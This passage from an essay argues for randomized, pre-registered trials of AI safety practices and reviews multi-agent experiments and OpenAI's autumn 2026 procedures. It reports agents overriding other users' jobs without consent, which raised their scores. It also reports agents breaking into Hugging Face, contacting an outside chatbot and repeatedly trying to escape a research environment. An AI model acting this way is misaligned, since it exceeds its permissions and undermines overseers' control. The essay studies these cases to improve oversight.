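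A higher safety score can reflect more caution rather than better work, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis. The researchers partly addressed this by including a single agent with an extra safety reminder, to see how much a reminder could do. They infer that the document worked mainly by making agents more cautious, so a company copying the arrangement should check for drawbacks of the added caution.

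### Agents that serve different people

In the first study, all nine agents had the same goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent a different user to serve, and the users had to share a scarce resource. The researchers compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served every user. They ran most of their 77 scenarios 20 times for each arrangement and used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives results for Anthropic's Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message one another.

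| What the users shared | Measure | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | A known order of priority |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Firm instructions to book the same day |
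| A group order or booking | One user's special request honored | About twice as often as the team | – | A block on checkout until the agent had read its messages |

Most of these outcomes measure whether the work got done, so they are indirect evidence about safety. They still show that the right remedy depends on what went wrong. A lead helped when nobody was setting priorities, but not when agents placed a group order before reading their messages. In the clinic, the instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71 to 95 percent, a better result than the coordinator produced. Letting the clinic's Opus 5 agents message one another, instead of using only shared notes and the calendar, lowered their success rate from 81 to about 70 percent.

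In the group-order experiment, the researchers reran episodes in which an Opus 5 team had ignored the special request. They included a control that many safety studies lack, rerunning the episodes with nothing changed, and 46 percent went well. With a lead in charge of checkout, 47 percent went well. A before-and-after study would have counted that as a success, because every original episode had failed. With the block on checkout, 73 percent went well.

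In the computing-budget scenarios, OpenAI's models and Alibaba's Qwen shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent four to seven times per episode on average. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. A trial that measured only the value of completed work could therefore favor agents that override one another.

### From agents to staff, and to the next model

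These experiments are direct evidence about teams of agents, which some developers already use on a large scale. OpenAI, for example, put 10,000 agents to work on a single math problem. The experiments are much weaker evidence about people. Psychologists described diffusion of responsibility among human bystanders in the 1960s, which gives some reason to expect a safety lead to help human teams too. But an agent told to look after one module has no career to protect and no friends on other teams, and a human safety lead may hesitate to rewrite a colleague's work.

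People and agents can also respond in opposite ways to the same message. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), researchers gave both the same warning about traffic. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. Mixed groups did better overall than groups made up only of agents, but in one mixed setting the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. A company whose staff work alongside agents would have to test mixed teams, because averaging the results of a study of people and a study of agents wouldn't show how the two perform together.

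Nine copies of a model are also less independent than nine people. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to split themselves between two services. The groups left capacity unused with all five models tested. With two of the models, giving each agent a different number instead of the same one clearly changed how many jobs the group completed, although agents chose each service about equally often in both cases. An extra reviewer that is a copy of the first may therefore overlook the same defect.

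Extra runs can't show whether an arrangement will work with the next model. Suppose researchers run each of five models 30 times on each of two tasks, for 300 runs in all, and runs with the same model and task have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 300 runs provide about as much information about models and tasks in general as 31 independent ones. Researchers would learn more from 50 tasks with six runs each. Even then, the experiment would be worth repeating with each new model, because the gap jumped from 5 points with Opus 4.1 to 59 with Mythos Preview.

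### OpenAI's requirements of autumn 2026

OpenAI changed its procedures several times after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On September 28, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. It was still writing the framework for this. A document dated November 18 describes a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. A model must pass this review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

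OpenAI does not appear to have published any comparison of projects with and without the documentation or the review. It has reported tests of particular barriers, such as the research environment that its strongest models keep trying to break out of. For an earlier set of safeguards, the trade publication IT Brief UK describes how the company replayed a few situations in which a model had misbehaved and found that the new controls caught far more of the bad actions. This is a useful check on repairs, but engineers who have studied a failure ought to catch it the second time, and the replay does not show how the controls would handle an unfamiliar one.

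What staff do can also differ from the written procedure. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a rule that staff should pause an activity if it triggered one of the most serious alerts and they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On September 20, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. If this alert was in the most serious class, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

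OpenAI has built a central switch that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Developers don't need a randomized trial to decide whether such a switch is worth having, because it works in a few steps and engineers can test it directly. A review meeting is harder to judge this way, because it may catch faults that the team would have missed or just approve what the team has already decided.

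OpenAI had a chance to test its new rules because it did not apply them all at once. In August it moved research jobs into more secure environments one at a time, starting with safety and alignment research. That order was reasonable, but it means the early jobs differed from the late ones. OpenAI could have kept its priorities and randomized the order only among jobs of similar urgency and risk.

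It could have introduced the documentation and reviews the same way. Suppose 48 similar projects have to adopt the new review and safety staff can train 12 project teams a month. The company draws lots for the order, and testers who don't know which projects have the review examine all 48 every month. In the second month they can compare 12 projects that have the review with 36 that don't, in the third month 24 with 24, and in the fourth 36 with 12. If results in different months were independent, this would be enough to detect a fall in the rate of serious defects from 30 to about 10 percent, but not a fall to 20. OpenAI would at least have learned whether the review had a very large effect, without delaying the rollout.

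### Leaving some teams without the new procedure

For some practices, a company should not withhold protection to run an experiment. If engineers know that a shared server gives agents a path to the internet, they should close the path for everyone immediately. They should also exclude the most dangerous projects from random assignment and give them every available safeguard.

The objection to making some teams wait is weaker for a new review procedure, because nobody knows whether it protects anyone. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, reviews that sounded sensible did not reliably make teams safer. Waiting teams would keep their existing procedure, and some may have to wait anyway because there are too few training staff.

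Unlike patients in a drug trial, the public has not agreed to bear the risk of an AI developer's experiment, so the developer should never wait for harm to occur outside the company in order to count it. In the 40-team design, the judges examine projects before they go ahead, and the company fixes any problems they find. Both groups therefore get more scrutiny than they would without the trial. An outside board should be able to stop the experiment if one group does much worse.

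### Secrecy and the wish for good news

A developer has legitimate reasons to hide the details of a security flaw, but it can publish the number of defects in each group without explaining how to exploit them. Outsiders could check the details it keeps confidential. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site workplace, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and rules on publication. Assessors with that kind of access could randomly assign projects to groups and judge the projects without knowing which group each was in.

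Commercial interest is the more serious threat, since a company gains from evidence that its safety practices work. If it measures ten outcomes of a useless procedure, one may improve by chance, and managers could publish only that one.

Registering a trial in advance makes it harder for a company to hide or reinterpret a disappointing result. Before randomly assigning teams, the company would file the list of teams, the main outcome, the method of analysis and a date for publishing the result, whatever it turns out to be. It could put a summary in a public registry and leave the confidential parts with the outside assessors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers make stronger claims only when outsiders can verify more of the work. The levels of verification, from lowest to highest, are stating what the researchers did, sharing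 the data and code, having an independent party confirm that both are complete, and repeating the study.

Anthropic employees helped write both studies of agent teams, and the company's fellowship program supported the work. Both studies still reported bad results for Anthropic's own models, which is somewhat reassuring. Outsiders can't tell how many companies have run similar experiments and kept the results private.

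### Findings with an expiry date

A developer may be using a different model by the time a six-month trial ends. This matters less for practices that depend on human behavior, such as protecting employees who report problems, than for tests of a model's abilities.

A trial's report should state which models the teams used and what changes would make the result out of date. The company could also permanently assign a small random share of low-risk projects, such as a tenth, to the older procedure. It would then notice when the newer one stopped helping.

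Experiments on agents are easier to repeat, but still expensive. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once in every arrangement would use about 5.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) and take 370 hours if run one after another. Twenty repetitions would use about 108 billion tokens. Few university researchers could afford that for every new model, but AI developers own the computers needed to do it.

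### Pooling results across companies

Several companies could run the same trial, each assigning its own teams by lottery. Two companies with 40 teams each would have the equivalent of about 552 independent projects, enough to meet the stricter threshold of p < 0.005 if the procedure halves missed defects. Five companies would have about 1,380 and could detect a fall in missed defects from 30 to 23 percent at the usual threshold. Each company would compare its own teams with one another, so differences in how careful the companies are would not bias the result.

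Developers would have to agree on what a serious defect is and how long judges should look for one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, might be a natural place to work out common definitions, because it already has a report on safeguards for advanced models that discusses assessing their effectiveness. An outside group should hold the data, because the forum's members share an interest in favorable results.

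Even a precise average effect across these companies would be a poor predictor of the effect at another company, because those that volunteered may be the ones whose managers already act on reviewers' findings. Each company should therefore record how often a reported defect led to a repair, so that others can compare their own records before adopting the procedure.
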